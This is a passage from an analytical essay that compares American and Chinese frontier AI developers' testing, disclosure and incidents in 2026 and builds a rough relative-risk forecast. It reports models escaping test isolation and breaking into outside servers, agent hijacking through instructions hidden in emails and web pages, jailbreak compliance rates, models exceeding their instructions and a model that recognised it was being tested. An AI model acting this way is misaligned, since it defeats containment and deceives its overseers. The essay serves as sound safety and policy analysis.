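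A foreign victim could likewise reveal an attack by a Chinese developer's model, but perhaps not identify the developer. On July 16, Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but not name the attacker. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the intrusion might have remained unexplained for a long time. A Chinese company whose model attacked a foreign server could also keep quiet, and Chinese newspapers would be unlikely to press it.

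China's state news agency, Xinhua, focused more on the Americans' motives. Its August 9 article *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) suggested that commercial hype might be behind the disclosures. It quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, who said that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's hacking ability "conveniently serves as an ad for it". It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" earlier in the year.

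The suspicion of advertising is reasonable for OpenAI's announcement, which emphasized how capable the models were. It explains the other cases poorly, because a company that wanted to advertise a dangerous model would not issue a vague statement, as Meta did, or wait for a newspaper to report the incident, as Google did.

Xinhua's article is also evidence about the Chinese press. It mentions neither Alibaba's model nor Kimi K3, though the news about Kimi K3 was already two days old. Neither model had broken into another organisation, but Xinhua did include AISI tests in which American models had exceeded their instructions without causing any known harm. AISI counted 19 such actions in tests of seven models, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who relied on Xinhua's article would have thought that only American models exceeded their instructions, though a single article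 proves little about the Chinese press.

AISI, a government body in a democracy whose job includes testing dangerous models, had gaps in its own precautions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI deliberately switched on internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters to see what the models could do, but also misconfigured some prompts. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

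American politicians reacted quickly, mostly with proposals. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress presented a bill that would require a kill switch in the most powerful models, AFP reported. After the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. The American government also called the companies to a meeting about safety evaluations, according to Xinhua. In Europe, new powers under the AI Act, which oblige providers of the most advanced models to reduce the risk of cyberattacks and loss of control, happened to take effect on August 2. China's guidelines on agents predate the summer's incidents.

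### The finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times worse

The best-known figure unfavorable to Chinese models comes from a September 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American frontier models it tested.

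CAISI defines *agent hijacking* as an attack that hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent abandons its task and does the attacker's work. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. CAISI also tested openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them and the American models with 8 percent, again a ratio of about 12.

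A ratio of 12 could mean that hijacking attempts worked 60 percent of the time on one model and 5 percent on the other, or 1.2 percent and 0.1 percent, and a user should worry much more in the first case. The finding is relevant to whether a developer is careless, since making a model resist attackers takes work, but it is not evidence of what DeepSeek would do after an accident.

Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers. This is the right test for someone who downloads the models, but it leaves out any filters in DeepSeek's own service. The evaluation was also hardly disinterested, since it was done in response to a presidential plan to assess "adversary AI", and the commerce secretary presented it as proof that American AI dominates. Still, DeepSeek had admitted in its own technical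 papers that its models were unusually vulnerable to jailbreaks, so the finding that they are easier to hack than US models is probably right in direction.

It is also old. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* examined what was then probably the world's most capable open model, made by the company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

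GLM-5.2's other results were mixed. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

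In June 2026, Remler still wrote in the present tense that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. He could not have used the GLM-5.2 results, which came a month later, but the models behind his figure were already about a year old. Anyone who repeats the figure now should name those models. GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese developer could largely close this particular gap, but not that DeepSeek improved, since another company made GLM-5.2.

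Remler also complained that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. CAISI had evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, for example. The department has since become faster. CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 attempted every kind of cyberattack the two agencies asked for, and its safeguards did not stop it.

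### What Chinese developers do before release

Weak safeguards in a finished model suggest that its developer put little work into them, but they do not show how much testing the developer did. For most of the period, the United States has had no equivalent of China's compulsory security assessment, but that assessment mainly concerns political content. On other dangers, leading Chinese developers have published results for fewer than 4 percent of their releases, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish long safety documents with their main models.

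Unpublished tests may exist. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as compliance, but they also found a growing network of institutions that can test models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. In July, its director presented a plan for testing agents' behaviour throughout a model's life. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has a set of tests that extends to catastrophic risks.

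The Shanghai laboratory doesn't seem to have legal power to demand a company's model before release. It also competes with the companies it would be testing, so its independence is doubtful, much like that of American companies that evaluate their own models.

Chinese companies do little better on published frameworks. None was on METR's list in late 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a framework that July with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, but the laboratory is not a company and its framework does not bind any company. METR's count is now a year old, and some Chinese companies have done more since. By October 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a department for what American laboratories call alignment (making a model follow its operators' intentions) and preparedness (planning against severe risks). A new department is a better sign than a speech because it costs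 money, but it will matter only if it can delay a release.

Independent testing in China has also begun to produce unwelcome results. In its October evaluation of DeepSeek V4.1, the Chinese company Fangcun reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Political censorship evidently still allows some criticism of leading Chinese models, at least on technical questions that don't embarrass the party.

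| Point of comparison | American developers | Chinese developers | Does it fit the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Long published reports, but poorly contained tests | Compulsory assessment, mainly of content, with few published safety results | Yes for publication, unknown for private testing |
| Published frameworks | Most leading companies have one | No company on METR's list in late 2025 | Yes |
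| Incidents disclosed | Four companies, mostly under outside pressure | One by its developers, one by a foreign firm | Somewhat, but there are too few cases |
| Response | Quick and detailed at two companies, thin at the others | Moonshot changed its training data, little known otherwise | Hardly tested |

### Why the comparison is not clean

Disclosure bias makes Chinese developers' records look better than they are, but they would probably have reported fewer incidents in 2026 even if everyone had disclosed everything, because their models were worse at hacking.

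The joint American and British tests of Kimi K3 show how large this difference was. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known software flaws into attacks. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI put the general American lead at roughly eight months. A model that cannot break into Hugging Face will not do so even if its developer contains it poorly. If weaker capabilities are the main reason for the milder Chinese record, Chinese incidents should become more serious as the models catch up.

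The number of incidents also depends on how many tests a developer runs. All the American break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, so a developer that never runs such tests can't have this kind of accident. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in about 47,000. A Chinese developer that contained its tests equally badly but ran only 5,000 of them would average about 0.1 incidents and have a 90 percent chance of none. Its clean record would come from testing less, which is the fault the forecast predicts.

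Outsiders find weaknesses in open models that might go unnoticed in closed ones. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may use in its own service, but tested the closed American models' safeguards with their makers' filters switched on. This comparison is fair to users, who get exactly these versions, but harsh on Z.ai as a developer. However, the decision to publish a model that will help with cyberattacks is also part of how a developer handles AI.

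The two groups also differ in more than their political systems. Mistral, a French company, publishes many of its models' weights, trails the American frontier and was missing from METR's list. In these respects it is more like Zhipu than OpenAI. Companies that are behind and short of computing power may skimp on safety work in any country. One company cannot settle the question, but Mistral's example makes it harder to attribute the whole Chinese gap to authoritarian rule.

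Finally, the forecast is about states, but nearly all the evidence is about private companies. Alibaba's engineers wrote openly about their model's misbehaviour, but that doesn't show that the army would do the same. Judging the Chinese state by the openness of Chinese companies probably makes it look more open than it is.

### Carelessness, concealment and learning so far

The forecast of careless practice is best supported on safeguards against misuse. The evidence is the weaknesses that CAISI found in DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and the shortage of published tests. On containment, the evidence of carelessness concerns American companies that had the models most capable of harm and had not checked whether their tests were connected to the internet. Nobody has shown that Chinese developers contain their tests any worse.

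For concealment, the gap in routine disclosure is large and well documented. There is no known case of a Chinese company or official hiding a serious frontier AI accident, but if one had been hidden successfully, we wouldn't know about it. Alibaba's paper is weak evidence against the forecast, because its developers had harmed no one outside the company and so had little to lose by publishing. The Hunan accident with Hello's self-driving car injured people and still became public, but it happened in the street, where passers-by could see it. A harder test would be a model that damaged something inside a Chinese ministry or bank, out of public view.

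The American record of learning from accidents is uneven. AFP reported that in early April 2026, a Mythos model being tested at Anthropic emailed Sam Bowman, who works there, to say it was on the internet, though it was supposed to be isolated. The first of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened that same month. Neither the Mythos near miss nor Alibaba's report in March prompted the search that uncovered the break-ins. Anthropic began that search within two days of OpenAI's public accident. It urged other companies to make similar searches, but no Chinese developer seems to have published the results of one.

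The only evidence from China is Moonshot's change to its training data, which can be checked. The two governments' institutes could test Kimi K3.1 Pro on the tasks that Kimi K3 attempted without refusing. A model that knows less about cyberattacks should do worse on these tasks, unless it learned the same things elsewhere or a user retaught it after downloading the weights.

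## Putting a number on the forecast

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few, and companies disclosed them too unevenly, to show how the risk of a serious AI accident in China compares with that in the United States. Anyone who wants a number still has to start from the accident records of physical industries and adjust. The result will be rough, but people who disagree about an "outsized likelihood" can then identify which input they reject.

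The number to estimate is a *relative risk*, which here means the rate of serious frontier AI accidents in China, for a given amount of activity, divided by the American rate. A relative risk of 1 means the rates are equal, and 3 means China's rate is three times as high, though China's rate could still be low if the American rate is tiny.

### Forecasting from similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that it would take 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

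Flyvbjerg (2006) retells this story in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* to explain *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The method needs no theory of what will go wrong. This is an advantage because people who reason from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic. An AI company makes the same mistake as the curriculum team if it judges its risk only from its own safeguards.

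The reference class must be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a true comparison, and such a class is hard to find for AI. "Dangerous industries in China" includes coal mines, while "frontier AI developers in one-party states" has only a handful of members and a few years of history. Flyvbjerg concedes that suitable classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. He also concedes that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes, and an AI catastrophe would be one.

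*Structured analogies* need fewer cases. Experts list past situations that resemble the current one, rate how similar each is, and note how each turned out. Someone else then derives the forecast from their answers. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested this method on decisions people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 60 percent for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

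A later test found a smaller benefit. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked experts to forecast the results of two government schemes, one of which subsidised laptops for students. In a simplified version of the method, where the experts made the final forecast themselves, analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 percent on average. Experts who recalled two or three analogies, or analogies very similar to the scheme, seemed to do better.

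Both findings count against relying on a single vivid case. Someone who thinks first of Chernobyl would also have to list Chinese reactors, airlines, chemical plants and mines, and rate each one. But few experts have direct experience of both a Chinese chemical plant and a Chinese AI laboratory, and no test of the method has involved anything like an AI catastrophe.

### Which causes carry over

Neither method explains why a past case should resemble a new one. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when a causal finding from one place holds in another. In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and someone wants to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, then

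effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

Suppose the treatment cures 10 percent of younger patients and 30 percent of older ones. It will cure 20 percent of patients in a city where half of them are older, and 24 percent in a city where 70 percent are.

The same adjustment can go wrong if the trial sorted people by language skill, which affects neither the treatment nor the disease but tends to rise with age. If New Yorkers are no older than people in Los Angeles but learn languages sooner, the Los Angeles result holds in New York unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The figures on language skill could look the same whether New Yorkers are older or learn sooner, so the forecaster has to know why the two cities differ.

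Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two places. Findings can carry over only through the unmarked mechanisms. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over, and the forecaster has to start again with data from the new place.

For Chinese AI, the chain might be that officials punish bad news, so staff hide faults, the faults go uncorrected, and accidents follow. The first link, from punishment to hiding, probably works much as it does in a mine or a hospital. The second, from hiding to uncorrected faults, should be marked as different, because outsiders can find undisclosed faults in an open model. The last link should be marked too, because an uncorrected fault in a chatbot does different damage from one in a reactor. But that difference does not affect the relative risk between China and America if such a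 fault is equally harmful in both countries.

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers like to list "threats" to a generalisation but avoid stating the "licensing assumptions" that would justify one, because explicit assumptions attract criticism. The same is true of the argument over accident records. Critics list differences between AI and reactors, and supporters list resemblances, but both seldom name the mechanism that is supposed to be the same.

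### A rule for discounting the record

One simple way to state the assumption is

relative risk for AI = (relative risk in the physical industry)^*w*

where *w* is a *transfer weight* between 0 and 1. At 0 the record is irrelevant and the answer is always 1. At 1 the record carries over fully. At 0.5 the rule takes the square root, so a relative risk of 4 becomes 2 and a relative risk of one quarter becomes one half. Good and bad records shrink towards 1 in the same proportion.

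The rule is a convenience, but it has a close precedent in medical statistics. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues combined eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Many of the studies used a different dose or timing from the one Britain was considering. Four assessors judged how much each difference had exaggerated or reduced the effect, as a proportion of the logarithm of the relative risk. Multiplying that logarithm by 0.3 is the same as raising the relative risk to the power 0.3. If an assessor thinks a study's circumstances doubled the logarithm, the matching transfer weight is 0.5.

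Adjusting for all the biases moved the combined odds ratio only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25, but nearly tripled its variance. (For rare outcomes, an odds ratio is almost the same as a relative risk.) A transfer weight should also be given as a range. A weight between 0.1 and 0.6 turns a relative risk of 3 in physical industries into one between 1.1 and 1.9 for AI.

Turner and colleagues also recommend judging a study's relevance without knowing its results. A forecaster should therefore set the transfer weight before looking up the accident rate, although they will already know the outcome of famous accidents such as Chernobyl.

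Statisticians have made cruder judgements than this. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that weights studies only by their design, giving randomised trials 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Those weights serve a different purpose, setting how much each study counts in an average, but they are just as much a matter of opinion.

A forecaster can make the opinion easier to criticise by building the weight from causes. Suppose half of a bad record (measured on the logarithm) comes from low income at the time, a fifth from small firms that nobody inspects properly, and the remaining three-tenths from fear and censorship. Suppose also that these causes carry over to AI by 0, 25 and 80 percent. The weight is then

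0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.29

A cause can operate in AI just as it did in industry and still have little effect on the ratio. Haste and regulators who lack independence, for example, are also present in American AI, so they raise the rate in both countries and mostly cancel out.

### Worked estimates

All the inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured the relative risk of a Chinese industry in a way that removes the effects of income, date and underreporting.

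If a country's accident rate in a physical industry is three times that of the comparison country, and this record has a weight of 0.3, the relative risk for AI is 3^0.3, or about 1.4. With the same weight, a good record with a relative risk of 0.7, such as Chinese aviation might supply, gives about 0.9. Someone who finds the two records equally relevant could use their geometric mean, about 1.45, which gives a relative risk for AI of about 1.1.

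The state's interest in control needs its own factor, because it may be stronger for AI than it was for coal. That interest might cut the risk by 30 percent if it makes developers more cautious, or raise the risk by 20 percent if it mostly produces secrecy. Multiplying the lower estimate by 0.7 and the higher by 1.2 widens the range to between 0.6 and 1.7.

A defender of the claim would say the weight is too low. The same party runs the courts, newspapers and ministries whatever the industry, so its faults should carry over to AI. With a physical risk of 3 and a weight of 0.8, the forecast is about 2.4.

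| Estimate | Physical risk | Weight | Control factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad record | 3 | 0.3 | None | 1.4 |
| Good record | 0.7 | 0.3 | None | 0.9 |
| Good record, cautious state | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Bad record, secretive state | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Defender of the claim | 3 | 0.8 | None | 2.4 |
| Concealment only | 5 | 0.8 | None | 3.6 |

The defender's weight requires at least four-fifths of the bad record to come from causes that AI shares. If half of the record comes from poverty, the weight cannot exceed 0.5 and the answer cannot exceed 1.7. The defender could avoid this limit if the figure of 3 already compared countries at the same income, but no study supplies such a figure.

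Even this defender does not get a very large ratio. For AI accidents to be ten times as likely in China, the physical risk there would have to be about 18 times as high at a weight of 0.8, and more than 2,000 times as high at a weight of 0.3.

Which input matters most depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.3, replacing the good record with the bad one multiplies the answer by 1.5, while moving the control factor from 0.7 to 1.2 multiplies it by 1.7. For people who use that weight, debating whether the party's wish for control makes developers careful is more useful than debating coal and aviation. At 0.8, the same change of record multiplies the answer by 3.2, so the choice of record becomes the main question to debate.

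### Concealment

Concealment should get a higher weight than carelessness because it depends less on the technology. The officials who delayed news of SARS and of the Lanzhou leak answered to the same party as those who would handle an AI accident. With a relative risk of 5 and a weight of 0.8, a serious AI accident in China would be about 3.6 times as likely to be hidden as one in the United States.

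This ratio of 3.6 is possible only if American companies and agencies hide less than about 28 percent of their serious accidents, because 3.6 times any larger share would exceed 100 percent.

Hiding accidents 3.6 times as often doesn't produce 3.6 times as many catastrophes, because accidents that become public can escalate too. Suppose two countries each have 100 serious accidents, and officials and companies hide 10 in the first and 36 in the second. If 30 percent of hidden accidents escalate, compared with 10 percent of public ones, the first country has 3 + 9 = 12 catastrophes and the second has 10.8 + 6.4, or about 17. That is 1.4 times as many. If the second country also has 1.4 times as many accidents, it has about twice as many catastrophes. The result depends heavily on how much more likely hidden accidents are to escalate, and nobody knows that for AI.

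### Replacing the analogy with evidence about AI

Medical researchers often have data from an old trial that only partly resembles the new one. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to use the old data without letting them dominate. The simplest is to multiply their influence by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.05, for instance, 400 old patients count as roughly 20.

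A forecaster can treat accident records similarly. Suppose the analogy suggests a relative risk of 1.4, and the forecaster discounts the physical accidents behind it to the equivalent of 20 AI incidents. If 20 comparable AI incidents then show no difference between the countries, averaging the logarithms of the two relative risks, 1.4 and 1, gives an estimate of about 1.2. After 180 such incidents the estimate is 1.03, so the analogy hardly matters. The discount determines how quickly new evidence overrides the analogy's estimate, while the transfer weight shrinks the estimate itself.

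Other methods in the review, called *dynamic borrowing*, give old data less influence when they conflict with the new. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that under one common method, the estimated influence of the old data goes to zero with enough evidence if there is any discrepancy between the two sets. Even when they agree perfectly, the estimate does not settle at full influence.

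There is far too little evidence about AI to put a number on the forecast. Chen and colleagues warn that dynamic methods may discount old data too little or too much, and a handful of incidents could easily skew their results. The incidents must also be comparable, and those of 2026 were not, because the American models were much better at hacking.

Direct evidence will therefore replace the analogy sooner in some areas than in others. It can already do so for resistance to misuse, where government institutes give both countries' models the same tasks. Containment will take longer, because outsiders need to know how many tests each developer ran and how closely it monitored them. For concealment, accident records from physical industries may remain the best guide for years, since successful concealment leaves no data. Direct evidence also goes out of date, and the finding that DeepSeek's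 agents were 12 times worse deserved less weight within a year.

### Common errors

1. Generalising from Chernobyl alone. The sign is a forecast that names one disaster and would not change if someone mentioned another industry. Asking what the answer would be with aviation's record usually exposes it.

2. Counting the same cause twice. A forecaster takes a physical risk of 3, which already includes the effects of fear and censorship, gets 1.4, and then multiplies by 1.5 "for censorship" to reach 2.1. The sign is the same word in the reasons for two inputs. Optimists do this as well, if they use China's good reactor record and then add a full discount for the party's wish for control, which may have helped to make the reactors safe. It is an easy mistake: Turner and colleagues admit that they treated the dose and timing of the injections as two independent biases when one would have been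 better.

3. Reading silence as safety. Here a lack of reports lowers the estimate, but the forecaster never says how likely a report would have been. Suppose there is an even chance that a ministry had a serious AI accident last year. If the public would hear of 90 percent of such accidents, hearing nothing lowers the chance to 9 percent. If the public would hear of only 10 percent, it lowers the chance to 47 percent.

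4. Comparing a real state with an ideal one. The forecast describes Chinese failings in detail and says nothing about how often the same things go wrong elsewhere. If Chinese developers miss six dangerous faults in ten and a perfect developer would miss none, the comparison has no meaningful ratio. If American developers miss four, the relative risk is 1.5.

5. Treating all authoritarian states as one. The conclusion mentions authoritarian states, but every input is Chinese. Russia and the Gulf monarchies would each need their own accident record, transfer weight and control factor, and the Gulf monarchies would also need a factor for their foreign suppliers.
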